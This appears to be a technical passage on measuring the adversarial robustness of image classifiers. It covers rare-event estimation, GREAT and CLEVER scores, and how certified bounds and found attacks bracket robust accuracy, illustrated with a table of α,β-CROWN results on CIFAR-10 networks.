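Rare-event methods estimate the probability that random noise changes the original network's label. This probability can be very small even when an adversarial example is close. Suppose an input with 784 features is at an l2 distance of 0.28 from a linear classifier's boundary. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 has a typical length of 1.4, five times that distance, but it changes the label only if its component towards the boundary exceeds 0.28, or 5.6 standard deviations. This happens about once in 93 million draws.

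Multilevel splitting estimates how often random noise causes an error, even when errors are very rare. Ordinary sampling would need hundreds of millions of draws to estimate a probability of one in 100 million accurately. Multilevel splitting reduces the work by breaking the event into stages. It first finds a margin that 10% of the noisy inputs fall below, then generates new samples below that margin and repeats the process. If eight stages each have a probability of 10%, the final probability is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. This estimate may be what matters for a faulty sensor, but it gives no lower bound on the distance an attacker needs.

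GREAT Score measures average robustness over pictures from a generative model. For each picture, it takes the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by √(π/2), or about 1.25. If three pictures have probability gaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, their values are 1.13, 0.63 and 0, and the score is 0.58. Because the score is an average, it doesn't show that the third picture has no robustness.

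*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) describes GREAT Score as a lower bound on average l2 robustness under certain assumptions, including that the generated pictures suit the task. The use of probabilities is another concern, because the factor of √(π/2) comes from a limit on how quickly a probability gap can change once it has been averaged over Gaussian noise. An ordinary network's own probabilities can change much faster. If the cat-and-dog classifier's scores are multiplied by 100, the probability gap at (0.5, 0.5) is almost 1 and the formula gives 1.25, although the boundary is still only 0.28 away.

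### Combining proofs and attacks

A picture's minimal adversarial distance lies between its certified bound and the distance of any adversarial example an attack finds. In the two-ReLU example, where the true distance is 0.5, linear bounds certify 0.417. If an attack finds an adversarial example at 0.52, an evaluator knows that the true distance is between 0.417 and 0.52.

In the same way, proofs and counterexamples give lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy for a whole test set at one radius. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained to be easy to certify, where α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 networks. The last column adds the pictures on which the verifier ran out of time.

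| Network | l-infinity radius | Proved robust | Proved robust or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 34.60% | 35.92% |

For the first network, 66.04% of the pictures are proven to have a minimal distance above 2/255. Another 27.38% have an adversarial example within that radius or were already misclassified, and 6.58% are undecided. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. The median minimal distance must also be above 2/255, since the proven share is more than half.

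The ranges also show when a ranking is uncertain. At 2/255, the ordinary CNN-7 has the higher certified accuracy by almost six percentage points, but the wide network could still be more robust because the verifier left 14.33% of the wide network's pictures undecided. More computation can narrow these ranges, but the amount required is large. Across the full set of six networks, including two for TinyImageNet, 2,994 cases ran out of time after 1,000 seconds each, for a total of nearly 35 days of computing.

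Using a CLEVER score instead of a certified bound as the lower end usually gives a much narrower range, but the range is no longer guaranteed. For the LeNet network in "CNN-Cert", the lower end of the average range would rise from 0.065 to 1.26, although the true average could be 0.5. On Inception-v3, the score would be higher than the attack distance for up to a quarter of the pictures.
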